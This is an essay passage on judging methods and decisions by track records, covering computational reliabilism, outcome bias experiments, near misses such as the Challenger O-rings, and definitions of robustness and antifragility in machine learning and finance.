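Clifton and DiGiovanni think guarantees of this kind do not help with the decisions they care about most. A meta-inductivist has to see how each prediction turned out. But Clifton and DiGiovanni want to know, for example, whether a particular intervention on an advanced AI system would lead to a catastrophe, and nobody has a list of past cases to consult. At best, people can observe proxies. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting next year's events may have no record of improving the next century, so inferring one from the other requires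 a further belief about how the two are connected.

The guarantees also assume that people can keep trying. With ten methods to choose from, the meta-inductivist needs 722 scored predictions before it is guaranteed to be within ten percentage points of the best method. After one prediction, the bound on that gap is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. A forager who tests mushrooms by eating them will not learn from a deadly one, although other foragers can. If a mistake permanently affects everyone, there may be no second attempt.

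These objections apply to choices that people make once, or whose results arrive too late to be useful. For such choices, Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgement when their principles don't settle the matter, and they accept that this might leave them with no idea how to benefit the long-run future. The objections don't apply to weather forecasts or spam filters, where the results arrive quickly and a day of errors does little harm.

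They have often heard the objection that a theory must be wrong if it leaves people so clueless. They reply that if we judge actions by their consequences, wanting clearer guidance is no evidence about what those consequences will be. That is fair, but a reader who finds their principles less compelling than they do could reasonably give more weight to a record on proxies. They doubt that plausible principles will often recommend simply extending a past trend, but they don't argue this in detail.

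### Trusting a program without looking inside

People often can't look inside a method even if they would like to. No human could check every step in the computations of a large program. Durán (2026), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that they don't need to. He extends Goldman's process reliabilism to computers and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable. Durán has a propensity in mind, not just a tally of past successes, so he needs some way for people to recognise it. He proposes three groups of "reliability indicators":

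- **Technical performance:** for example, accuracy, error rates, results on unfamiliar data, and whether the same techniques have worked elsewhere.
- **Scientific practice:** whether the program's concepts and assumptions fit established knowledge, and what expertise went into building it.
- **Social assessment:** whether other researchers have tested, debated and reproduced its results.

Durán compares this with trusting a microscope. We rely on it because its makers used the laws of optics, trained people use it, and other scientists can confirm what the users see.

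His main example of why a success rate isn't enough is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The program ranked a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group 95.4% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't just memorised noise. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

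Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on this basis, however accurate the program is. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the program had no connection with anything researchers know about why people commit crimes. He is surely right. But a defender of track records could say that the problem is this particular record. The program was good at separating two sets of photographs, and it could have done that using any systematic difference between them. Nobody had tested the claim people wanted to make, which was about strangers. So the example shows that a high score on one collection is not enough, but leaves open whether a high score on a wide and well-chosen range of faces would be.

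A better case for Durán is a program that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. Doctors had assumed that the program compared patients who received the same care. But asthmatic patients may have done well because hospitals treated them more intensively. If so, a hospital that sent them home on the program's advice would take away the care that had made the predictions correct. A longer record from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the low rating. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see the danger without knowing how the program calculated risk.

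A program with a good track record can still contain a fault that appears only in new conditions. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its flight. Its navigation software came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The software tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the number was too large. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed this problem, but a formal check of the code against the new flight conditions would have. Durán counts such checks among his indicators of reliability, so his approach does use a program's inner workings when someone can examine them.

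Durán discusses the rocket in answer to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys argued that a single outrageous error, such as a face-recognition program naming the wrong person as a suspect, can be a good reason to stop trusting a program, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán takes the challenge seriously. He traces such errors to a missing, incorrect or inadequate indicator, and sets out conditions under which people should suspend or revise their opinion of the program. This amounts to asking what caused an error, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

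### Who judges the indicators?

Grote and colleagues raise a deeper worry about two of the indicators in earlier versions of computational reliabilism, a history of successful use and the judgement of experts. These are informative in a field where people already know how to use such programs and how far to trust them, but machine learning tends to unsettle those standards. For example, legal scholars disagree about how much weight a judge should give to a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. If the experts don't yet know how far to trust the program, a theory that relies on their judgement may presuppose the answer it was meant to provide.

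The objection is strongest when the indicators aren't independent. If doctors trust a diagnostic program only because of its test score, their trust is not a second reason to rely on it. The objection is weaker when other people bring new evidence. Durán's favourite example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The BenevolentAI team largely accepted this warning for patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion. The researchers who gave the warning knew about viruses and drugs from sources other than the program, so their scrutiny was an independent check.

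Durán concedes that he has no general rule for weighing the indicators or resolving conflicts between them. Two people could therefore examine the same indicators and reach opposite verdicts, which is a considerable problem for anyone who hoped to replace a success rate with something better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, whether people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. It treats reliability as giving people reasons to use an output, though further evidence can still defeat those reasons.

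Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, propose three amendments to the theory. They point out that people form the beliefs, not programs, so the program and its user have to be reliable together. They describe a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will sometimes doubt it. Suppose the robot gives 90 such labels in good light, one of them wrong, and 10 in poor light, five of them wrong. A novice who believes every label will be right 94% of the time, while a trained user who ignores the labels from poor light will be right about 99% of the time on the labels they believe.

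Their second amendment is that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. The robot also maps radiation, and a false belief that a room is safe could kill somebody. Some philosophers would reply that the stakes don't affect the evidence for a belief and should change only the decision to act on it. On both views, the officer outside the room should require a higher success rate before relying on the robot's report that the room is safe.

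Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users can't judge the indicators and need independent certifiers. Developers should give these certifiers a "construction model" that describes the main components, how they interact, and the problems the developers foresee. Users then don't have to look inside the system, but only because the certifiers have done so to some extent. Users also need a reason to trust the certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt rely on public scrutiny to expose bad ones, which is reasonable where critics can speak freely and mistakes come to light.

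### What Norman would need to know

BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is a purer test of whether reliability is enough, because his power is flawless and he has no evidence about it. Most people share BonJour's feeling that Norman isn't justified when his power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways for a reliabilist to accommodate this. Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on how well each has worked in the past, and that clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list. Lyons requires any belief that isn't inferred to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does, which rules out Norman's power if he got it from a recent encounter with radioactive waste.

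Goldman's suggestion explains our reaction, but it relies on track records again, since people use them to compile the lists. Lyons's condition has the odd consequence that Norman would presumably be justified if he had been born with his power and grown into it, although he would have no more evidence than in the original case. A reliabilist can also insist that Norman is justified as he is. But calling him justified doesn't help him decide whether to bet on his belief, because to him it is a hunch like anyone else's, and most such hunches are worthless.

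Suppose Norman writes down where he thinks the President is on ten different days, checks each answer afterwards, and finds that he was right every time. Suppose also that a guess has a 10% chance of being right, and that before the test a friend puts the probability that Norman is clairvoyant at one in a million, and the probability that he picks up the President's movements from news he doesn't remember hearing at one in a thousand.

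| Explanation | Probability before the test | Probability after ten correct answers | Chance that the next answer is right at home | Chance in a room without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 10% |
| Forgotten news | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 10% |
| Clairvoyance | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

*The figures are invented, and assume that forgotten news and clairvoyance never give a wrong answer.*

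The friend can now trust Norman's next answer at home almost completely, without knowing how he does it, because both remaining explanations lead to the same forecast. Clifton and DiGiovanni's requirement still applies, since the friend assumes that tomorrow will be like the ten days of the test, but it is easy to meet. If someone asks Norman to locate the President from a sealed room, the explanations lead to different forecasts, and his chance of being right is only about 10%, which another thousand correct answers at home wouldn't raise.

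Correct answers from the sealed room would be evidence that Norman is clairvoyant. Each one is ten times as likely if he is clairvoyant as if he relies on the news, so four in a row would raise the probability of clairvoyance from 0.1% to about 91%, even though the friend would still have no idea how clairvoyance works.

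## Good decisions and good outcomes

A belief is correct if it matches the facts. Choices are harder to judge because their outcomes depend partly on luck. A decision is good if it makes sense given what the person could know and reasonably expect at the time, even if it turns out badly.

Suppose a bag holds seven red balls and three black ones, and anyone may bet $100 at even odds on the colour of the next ball. On average, a bet on red gains

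0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100 = $40

and a bet on black loses $40. For someone who knows what is in the bag and can afford to lose $100, red is the better choice. Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026) has names for the four things that can then happen.

| Decision | Ball drawn | Result | Chance, given the decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: bet on red | Red | Win $100 | 70% | Deserved win |
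| Good: bet on red | Black | Lose $100 | 30% | Bad beat |
| Bad: bet on black | Black | Win $100 | 30% | Dumb luck |
| Bad: bet on black | Red | Lose $100 | 70% | Just deserts |

If a black ball comes out, the person who bet on black is $200 better off than the person who bet on red. Black was still the worse bet, and anyone who repeats it because it won will probably lose money. Poker players call this mistake "resulting".

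If red comes up 70% of the time, someone who always bets on red loses three bets in ten, but none of those bets was a mistake. A method with a high success rate can also be a bad one. For example, a bet that wins $1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $100 has an average loss of about $9.

Whether a decision is good depends on what the person could have known as well as what they believed. If a bettor chooses black without reading the list of contents printed on the side of the bag, the decision is careless even if it matches the bettor's hunch.

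### A choice that is never the best

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the sensible option is certain not to be the best one. Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

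Almost everyone who discusses the case thinks that Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. If we score a complete cure as 100, relief as 80 and death as −10,000, drug A is worth about 80, whereas B and C are each worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950

Now suppose Jill has 1,000 such patients and can't test for the blood type that determines which drug is deadly. If she gives them all drug A, she never chooses the best drug. A doctor who tosses a coin between B and C will choose the best drug for about 500 patients and kill the rest. If we scored the two doctors by how often they chose the best drug, the coin-tosser would get about 50% and Jill would get zero. So a track record of choices has to include how good or bad the results were, not just how often the choice was the best one available.

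Objectivists deny that drug A is the right choice. They hold that the right action is the one that would in fact have the best consequences, so if B is the cure, Jill ought to prescribe B. Fred Feldman accepts this conclusion about a case with the same structure. Mason defends prospectivism, on which the right action is the best one given what a reasonable person in that position would believe. She argues that the case is so clear because Jill shouldn't take a large risk of killing her patient, which suggests that morality covers how to handle risk as well as which results are good.

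Peter Graham defends objectivism by pointing to how people take advice. Suppose you have promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6, but all your evidence indicates that it's earlier. A friend who knows the time tells you that you ought to turn on the light. The friend seems to be right, although your evidence didn't support turning it on. Mason answers that the friend is reporting what the friend's own evidence supports. If a knowledgeable colleague told Jill that she ought to prescribe B, she would ask how the colleague knew, rather than reply that this was false given her own evidence.

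Prospectivism also faces a difficult case, which Mason adapts from Holly Smith. If Jill chooses treatment E, the patient will most likely lose a foot. One of treatments F and G will cure him and the other will kill him. A more reasonable doctor could work out from Jill's evidence which is the cure, but Jill knows that she can't. By the standard of reasonable belief, E is the wrong treatment, yet in a clear sense she should choose it. Mason concludes that we also need a subjective "ought" that takes account of a person's actual limitations.

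This dispute is partly about words, since people use "right" in several senses, as Mason accepts. But the different senses matter for different practical questions. Learning afterwards that B was the cure helps Jill with her next patient. That patient has a reason to find another doctor, though, if Jill chose E because she couldn't interpret the evidence, even though E was the sensible choice for her.

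### Standards and decision procedures

In the three-drug case, someone who insists on getting the best result has to gamble with the patient's life. Critics had raised a related objection to act-utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. They argued that trying to apply the theory led to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory can provide a standard for judging choices even if it isn't meant to be consulted for every choice.

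Railton (1984) developed the distinction for consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by how much good they produce. Objective consequentialism is a standard, on which an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of the available acts. Subjective consequentialism is a decision procedure that requires people to work out which act would do the most good and then try to do it. Railton accepts the standard but rejects the procedure, because following it often makes things worse. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentration will stop concentrating. Someone who must first calculate how long to deliberate must also calculate how long to spend on *that* calculation, and so on without end.

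Emergencies are the simplest example. Suppose a person who acts immediately does the best thing in 85 emergencies out of 100. Stopping to think would reveal the mistake in the other 15, but it would make help come too late in 60 of the 100. Acting immediately is then a much better habit than deliberating. By Railton's standard, the person still acts wrongly in those 15 cases, even though the habit behind the mistakes is the best one available. He adds that a habit should be judged by the total good it does, not by the number of right acts, so a few disastrous mistakes could outweigh many small successes.

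A good habit can even lead someone to act wrongly on purpose. Railton imagines Juan, who normally sees his wife Linda every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, knowing that the fare would have done more good if it had paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton concludes that the trip was wrong, but that Juan may still have the character he ought to have. A less devoted Juan might have become cynical and self-centred, and done less good over his life.

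A standard may seem useless if people shouldn't follow it. Bernard Williams thought it a serious problem for consequentialism that it might have to withdraw from decision making in important areas of life. Railton considers an extreme case in which a demon punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason as Kant recommended. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton argues that this wouldn't make the theory false, because whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are separate questions. Other philosophers require that people always be able to teach a moral theory openly without violating it. Railton replies that this requirement assumes consequentialism is false, because it exempts teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences.

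His more practical answer is that the standard lets people compare procedures. Which procedure does the most good, and when, is a difficult empirical question. A hospital can test two rules for which patients to treat first by counting how many survive under each, and the nurses can then follow the better rule without thinking about the standard. So the standard is useful when somebody can observe a procedure's results over many cases, but nearly useless when nobody can, as with the one-off choices that worry Clifton and DiGiovanni. They also doubt that past success can justify the principles we use to make choices.

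### Outcome bias

People often judge single decisions by their results even when they have the information to judge the decision itself. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in five experiments with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the main example, a painful heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In some versions of the case the operation succeeds, and in others the man dies.

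In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). They were told to rate the quality of the thinking, not the result. On average, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the matched pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them, which probably reduced the effect. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no but still gave higher ratings to successes.

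The third experiment used monetary gambles, so that nobody could suspect the decider of having private medical knowledge. In one gamble, a man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, the result of the gamble he had declined still affected their ratings. They rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

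The fourth experiment tested whether students had taken "quality of the decision" to include the result. Baron and Hershey analysed only the ratings of students who said that outcomes shouldn't affect them. They also told the students that the physician knew nothing more than they did and wouldn't perform the operation, so a death couldn't reflect poor surgery. The bias was smaller, about 3 points on the 60-point scale, but the students also predicted that the luckier physicians would be more competent in future.

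In the last experiment, the bias led students to prefer the worse decision maker. Each of 111 students imagined sharing winnings with a partner, another student who twice chose a deck and drew a card. A red card won $20 for both students, and a black card won nothing. An ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, while a mystery deck had an unknown mixture. In some versions, the partner drew from the mystery deck first, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck.

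That switch made sense only after a black card. If we start by treating every mixture in the mystery deck as equally likely, one black card lowers the chance that the deck's next card is red to 1/3, so the ordinary deck, at 1/2, is better. One red card raises the chance to 2/3, so switching is a mistake. But in the version where the other student drew red both times, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. When both cards were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

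Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. A bad result may draw attention to the arguments against a decision. They found some evidence of this, but not enough to explain the whole effect. Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One participant thought a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". People may also have learned the useful rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and then applied it where it doesn't hold.

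Twenty students is a very small sample, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the first experiment online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They used only the bypass operation and showed each person one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier rating. The table gives the average ratings on the scale from −3 to 3 and *d*, a standard measure of effect size equal to the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

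| Study and decision maker | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 1988, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 2023, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 2023, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The bias clearly replicated, and the new effects are large by the usual conventions. They can't be compared directly with the original ones, because the 1988 students each rated both versions. The new participants also had to answer questions about the scenario first, including whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn more of their attention to the outcome. But people didn't judge by outcomes alone, since on average they still rated the decision as correct when the operation failed.

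The new study gives weaker evidence that people show the bias even when it contradicts their own principles. Most participants thought that outcomes *should* count. The 44 who said outcomes shouldn't count still rated successes higher (*d* = 0.64), but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

### Basketball coaches

Professional coaches have far more experience of judging decisions than the participants in these experiments, and much more at stake. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) used data from more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games to study how coaches react to results. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one. Price reports in *The Blame Game*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that the two have nearly identical winning percentages over the five games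 before and the five games after. A coach should therefore react to both results in much the same way when judging whether the starting line-up works.

Coaches change their starting line-ups more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins. BYU, where the three economists worked, reports in *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* that coaches made changes about a third of the time after narrow losses and a quarter of the time after narrow wins. Price gives a smaller increase than these fractions imply, 17%, perhaps because the two accounts count different games as narrow.

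Coaches also react to luck they can't control. A team has very little influence over how accurately its opponents shoot free throws, because nobody may block them. Yet when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but opponents' good free-throw shooting is no reason to change the line-up.

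Some of these changes could have been sensible for the coach even if they didn't help the team. Owners fire coaches who lose, so a coach may want to be seen responding to a defeat. In that case the owner has the outcome bias, not the coach. The economists estimate that overreacting leads to about one extra loss per team each season, though this figure comes from a model of what would have happened otherwise.

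### When outcomes are evidence

Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the decision maker knew something the judge doesn't, the outcome may be a clue to it. For example, a patient can't follow most of a surgeon's reasoning, but can find out how earlier patients did. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

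A single outcome is usually weak evidence, though. Suppose that good decision makers succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, and that a judge starts with even odds. After one success, the probability that this person is a good decision maker is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58

Each success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes nine successes in a row, because 1.4⁸ is about 15 and 1.4⁹ is about 21. But a good decision maker succeeds nine times in a row only about 4% of the time.

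A realistic record includes failures, each of which multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and so cancels out about one and a half successes. A person who succeeds in exactly 70% of cases therefore needs about 36 independent decisions to reach 95%. Because luck varies, a good decision maker has only a roughly even chance of reaching 95% within 36 decisions. Few people get that many comparable chances to choose a business partner or plan a war.

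One outcome can be strong evidence when good decision makers almost never get it. Suppose careful surgeons lose 1% of their patients in a certain routine operation and careless ones lose 20%. If a surgeon is equally likely to be careful or careless, a single death raises the probability that the surgeon is careless to about 95%. A single survival raises the probability that the surgeon is careful to only about 55%. So it can be reasonable to investigate disasters and not successes, as governments usually do. Baron and Hershey give space-shuttle accidents as an example of outcomes that suggest bad decisions when we know nothing else.

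This defence doesn't work for their experiments, because the participants had all the relevant information that the decision makers had. The bypass operation carried the same 8% risk of death whether the physician chose it after careful thought or by tossing a coin, so the patient's survival is no evidence about the quality of the decision.

The death can be evidence that the operation is more dangerous than the physician thought, and so a good reason to revise the figure for future patients, but usually not by much. If 8% came from 80 deaths in 1,000 operations, one more death raises it to about 8.1%. The death doesn't change what the physician could have known beforehand. Participants might also have doubted that they had all the information. Baron and Hershey can't rule this out, but they count it as a bias too unless people have a good reason for the doubt.

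Outside the laboratory, people judging a decision rarely know everything the decision maker knew, so ignoring the outcome would often discard evidence. It makes more sense to judge the reasoning first and then use the outcome only as evidence about what remains unknown. According to Amstat News, the poker player Annie Duke learned from a group of leading players who discussed difficult hands this way. A player had to describe the cards, the opponents and the state of the game without revealing their own decision or who had won.

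### Near misses

A near miss is a bad outcome prevented by luck. A record that lists only outcomes shows it as a success, although it may be evidence of danger. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on how people judge such cases. They described the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had made questionable decisions. In different versions, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

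Near misses also affected the risks that people took themselves. In another experiment, participants who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover on through bad weather. In 2012, Dillon and Tinsley, with Matthew Cronin, reported that people tend to take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but become more cautious when they see it as a disaster that *almost* happened.

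The physicist Richard Feynman described the same mistake in the American space shuttle programme. He served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident and wrote an appendix to its report. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it.

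Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and those shuttles had returned safely. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage meant that something was wrong. Nobody understood the cause well enough to be sure that the next ring wouldn't erode further. He compared the rings with a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

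The count of safe flights was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, whereas managers put it at 1 in 100,000. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th mission, after 24 safe flights. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so that record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure. At 95% confidence, 24 flights without a loss rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

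The damaged rings were far more informative than the safe returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound joint never fails and has damaged rings on 1 flight in 100. A flawed joint has damaged rings on 25 flights in 100, and the shuttle is lost on two of those 25. An engineer initially thinks the joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed, then examines a shuttle that has returned safely with damaged rings. The safe return alone would raise the probability that the joint is sound from 50% to 50.5%, but including the damage lowers it to about 4%.

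## Robustness, fragility and antifragility

*Challenger*'s last launch was colder than all 24 earlier shuttle launches, and cold rubber is slower to spring back and seal a gap. Suppose one kind of rubber-sealed joint works at any temperature and another fails below 5°C. Both will get through any number of warm launches, so 24 successful ones are no evidence of which kind the shuttle has.

A record of success in calm conditions can mislead even when stressful conditions differ only in degree, because many small shocks may do less harm than one large one. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, compare a jump of one millimetre with a jump of thirty feet. Someone who makes the small jump 9,144 times drops thirty feet in total and is unharmed, but a single thirty-foot jump could be fatal. Similarly, about three million earthquakes a year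 are too weak to do any damage, and a building that has stood through thousands of them may still collapse in a strong one.

### What has to stay stable, and when

Engineers call a method robust if it keeps working when conditions change, but that description leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness for machine learning by four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that may change, a domain of changes to consider, and a tolerance for how much the target may move. If T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, then T is robust when

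distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α, for every m in D

Suppose a program detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays with 94% accuracy on one hospital's machine. On three other machines, its accuracy would be 93%, 91% and 82%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the program is robust over the first two of these other machines but not over all three. With a tolerance of two points, it is robust only over the first. This is true even if nobody swaps the machines, because the definition concerns what would happen if someone did.

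Grote and colleagues add that the harm from errors should determine the tolerance. A program that helps doctors choose treatments should have a much smaller tolerance than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The choice of which changes to test can matter as much as the tolerance. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, a language model that is now old, on mathematical word problems with altered wording. On a scale where lower numbers mean less disruption, spelling changes scored 10 for the smallest model and 2 for the largest, while changes involving negation scored 22 and 18. The largest model was much more robust to misspelling than the smallest, but only slightly more robust to negation.

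Robustness is also different from accuracy. The reading on a stopped clock is perfectly robust because it never changes, whatever the time is. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that demanding too much robustness leaves only methods that are useless in this way. Suppose a program labels 101 shades of grey, from white to black, as "light" or "dark", and we require that neighbouring shades always get the same label. If white is "light", then the next shade must be "light" too, and so must every shade after it, including black.

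Hornischer applies this argument to realistic images of handwritten digits, assuming that gradual changes can turn any such image into any other, and then proves a more general version without that assumption. One way to avoid the conclusion is to let the range of harmless changes depend on the input, so that a clear "2" must withstand larger changes than a smudged one. Hornischer thinks this condition is too weak, because the range may be tiny, and considers a version based on probabilities more promising. A sensible robustness claim has to allow the label to change near a boundary.

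### Four threats to robustness

Freiesleben and Grote describe four ways in which a model that did well in testing can fail in use:

- Conditions may shift naturally, as when a program that graded eye photographs as well as specialists did couldn't grade many of those taken in poor light at clinics in Thailand.
- The method's own use may change the cases, as when loan applicants learn what a program rewards and adjust their behaviour to get a better score.
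- The model may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on.
- Someone may attack it deliberately, as researchers did when they disrupted a vision system for self-driving cars by placing a coloured patch in the scene.

More test cases from the original source won't reveal most of these problems. Records from before a lender adopts the program can't show how applicants react to it. Retraining on the new applicants helps for a while, but they may then adapt to the retrained program. Mathematicians have found stable points where this cycle stops, but only under demanding conditions.

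A method's success rate on ordinary inputs also doesn't show how well it will work under attack. Suppose a program misreads one image in a million. Someone who photographs ordinary scenes will hardly ever see it fail, but an attacker who finds one of the misread images can show it to the program every time, raising the error rate to 100% without changing the program. Developers have built defences, but these tend to work only against particular kinds of attack.

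### The shape of the response

Freiesleben and Grote's definition concerns whether a result stays within limits. Taleb and Douady ask whether variation does harm on average, which they judge from the shape of the response. They compare the result at a value x with the average of the results at x − Δ and x + Δ. If the average is worse, the thing is fragile to variation of that size. If the average is better, it gains from variation, which is the main part of what Taleb calls antifragility.

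Suppose the delay on a road, in minutes, is (cars/10)². With 100 cars, the delay is 100 minutes. With 80 cars it is 64 minutes and with 120 it is 144, so the average is 104. Traffic that alternates between 80 and 120 cars causes more delay than a steady 100, although the average number of cars is the same. If traffic alternates between 60 and 140, the average delay is 116 minutes. Doubling the variation quadruples the extra delay from 4 minutes to 16.

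Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Taleb's 2012 book *Antifragile* gives an example of the opposite payoff. Oil costs $10, and a buyer pays $1 for an option, the right to buy oil at $10 next year whatever it costs then. If the price is still $10 or has fallen, the buyer loses the $1. If it has risen to $12, the buyer makes $2 on the oil and $1 overall.

| Response | Lower value | Middle value | Higher value | Average of lower and higher | Effect of variation |
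|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of (cars/10)² minutes, at 80, 100 and 120 cars | 64 | 100 | 144 | 104 | Harmful |
| Delay of one minute per car, at 80, 100 and 120 cars | 80 | 100 | 120 | 100 | None on average |
| Profit on the option, at $8, $10 and $12 | −$1 | −$1 | +$1 | $0 | Beneficial |

The second road is robust by Taleb and Douady's check, because variation doesn't change its average delay. But its delay still ranges from 80 to 120 minutes, so it is robust by Freiesleben and Grote's definition only if the tolerance is at least 20 minutes. Someone who uses the road every day may care only about the average, but someone with a plane to catch needs a limit on the worst delay.

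The check works because of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. A function f is convex if its graph curves upwards, like the squared delay. For any convex f and any varying quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E means the average. To see why, draw the straight line that touches the curve at the average value of X. A convex curve never goes below this line, so the average of f(X) is at least the average height of the line. On a straight line, the highs and lows cancel out, which leaves the height at the average value of X, and that is f(E[X]). For a concave function, which curves downwards, the inequality is reversed. Since delay is a harm, a convex delay means a concave benefit, and variation makes things worse.

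A forecast based on average conditions can be biased. In Taleb and Douady's example, a government expects 9% unemployment and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If the two rates are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion. The forecast is 112.5 billion too low, even though the government has the average unemployment rate right.

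Taleb and Douady recommend a similar check for banks. Suppose a bank would lose $1 billion if share prices fell by 10%, $3 billion if they fell by 15%, and $9 billion if they fell by 20%. A test at 15% alone shows a loss that the bank may be able to absorb. Adding the other two levels shows that losses are accelerating. Taleb and Douady mention Dexia, a bank that got into financial trouble a few days after passing a stress test. The case illustrates the danger of testing one level of stress, but they give no figures for it, so it doesn't show that their check would have caught the problem.

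The check can be done without knowing how likely a 20% fall is, which is an advantage when nobody knows, but it requires a fair idea of what such a fall would do. Taleb and Douady reply that a ruler with the wrong markings can still show that a child is growing. That is true if the ruler is consistently wrong, but a bank's model may be accurate for small falls and badly wrong for large ones.

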